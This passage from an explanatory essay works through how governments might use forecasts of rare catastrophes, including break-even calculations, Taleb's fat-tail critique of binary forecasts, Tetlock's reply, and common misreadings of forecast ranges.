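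When the size of the team's error is unknown, the government can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. The $1 billion programme breaks even at a probability of 0.02%, so it is worth buying unless the mean of 0.74% is more than 37 times too high. The $30 billion programme breaks even at 0.6%, so a mean about a fifth lower would reverse the decision. Small groups forecasting rare events can't guarantee that much accuracy. The government should treat the $30 billion programme as a close call and look for a cheaper version or better evidence.

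### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

These calculations assume that the event kills exactly 10 million people. If the forecasters meant at least 10 million, the estimate of 74,000 expected deaths is too low, possibly by a lot. The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made this problem the basis of a long attack on forecasting tournaments.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up but bets on it going down. The two are consistent because the trader expects a small rise but sees a slight chance of an enormous fall. Someone who scored only the prediction would learn very little about the bet.

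The size of the error depends on how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Taleb considers fat-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A smaller α makes huge events more likely. If α is greater than 1, the average size of an event above the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With α = 2, an event that kills at least 10 million people kills 20 million on average, and the expected toll doubles to 148,000. With α = 1.15, which Taleb uses in one example, the average event kills 77 million and the expected toll is about 567,000. That difference is much larger than the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means.

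At α = 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) cites an estimate that puts α for pandemic deaths in this range. In reality, the average is finite because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. With α = 1 and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, the average event with more than 10 million deaths would kill about 67 million people.

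The same paper calls superforecasting a "masquerade" because it scores people on yes-or-no questions and then seems to offer their skill as a guide to extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, and never to provide such a guide. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the skill may disappear as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be for that to happen.

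Tetlock and colleagues' stronger reply is that precaution also requires probabilities. Governments can't prepare fully for every feared catastrophe, including those involving genetically modified crops and particle accelerators, so they have to judge which are plausible. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms while catching the same number of real dangers. In the illustration Tetlock and colleagues give, when both groups catch half of the real dangers, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%.

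Those rates apply to fairly common events. Suppose they also held for dangers with a 0.74% chance of occurring. Among 10,000 such cases, 74 would occur, and superforecasters would catch 37 of them while raising about 1,590 false alarms. That is 43 false alarms for every real warning, compared with 83 for ordinary forecasters. A government acting on superforecasters' warnings would still be wrong most of the time, which Taleb thinks it should accept.

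Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask in their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, whether a rise in the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Often it wouldn't, but it would if the break-even point lay between the two numbers. For the $30 billion programme, for example, the break-even point of 0.6% lies between 0.47% and 0.74%. Tetlock and colleagues had already offered a more persuasive example, asking what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

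The rejoinder also contains a formula that suggests a partial remedy. When harm is measured in deaths, the expected harm from events above a threshold K equals K times the probability of exceeding K, plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding every higher number. A forecast with one threshold supplies only the first part, but forecasters can give probabilities for several thresholds. Say the team's mean is 0.74% for at least 10 million deaths, 0.1% for at least 100 million and 0.01% for at least a billion. The expected toll is then at least

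10 million × 0.74% + 90 million × 0.1% + 900 million × 0.01% = 254,000.

That is more than three times the original figure. The formula counts only the extra deaths at each step, so it doesn't count the first 10 million twice. Taleb is right that a single yes-or-no forecast can badly understate the harm, but combining several forecasts can correct much of the error. However, 180,000 of the 254,000 deaths depend on the two smallest probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

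### Common misreadings

A reader who mistakes the range for a 90% interval will think there is only about a 5% chance that the true risk is above 2.0%. The newsletter reported only that none of five people gave a higher number.

The midpoint of the range is a poor estimate because it ignores every forecast except the lowest and the highest. The midpoint of 0.1% and 2.0% is 1.05%, more than double the headline number and well above the mean. Using it would make the $30 billion programme look $22.5 billion better than doing nothing, instead of $7 billion.

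A reader can mistake disagreement among forecasters for even odds. *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (Edge, 2015) reports that Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 35% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound, with a median of 75%, and that Obama said it seemed like a coin flip. The median and the midpoint of the range (65%) were both above 50%. Asking why the estimates differed was more useful. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the head of the CIA's bin Laden team gave 95% and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, gave 60%. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes about Iraq's weapons.

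A narrow range does not necessarily mean the evidence is strong. Five forecasters who all gave between 0.4% and 0.6% might have read the same article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that one person's set of probabilities can be narrow for reasons other than having a lot of evidence.

Treating a 0.5% chance as "it won't happen" is a reasonable bet about one event in one year, but not about many events together. A government that faces fifty independent dangers, each with a 0.5% chance a year, has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of them within the year.
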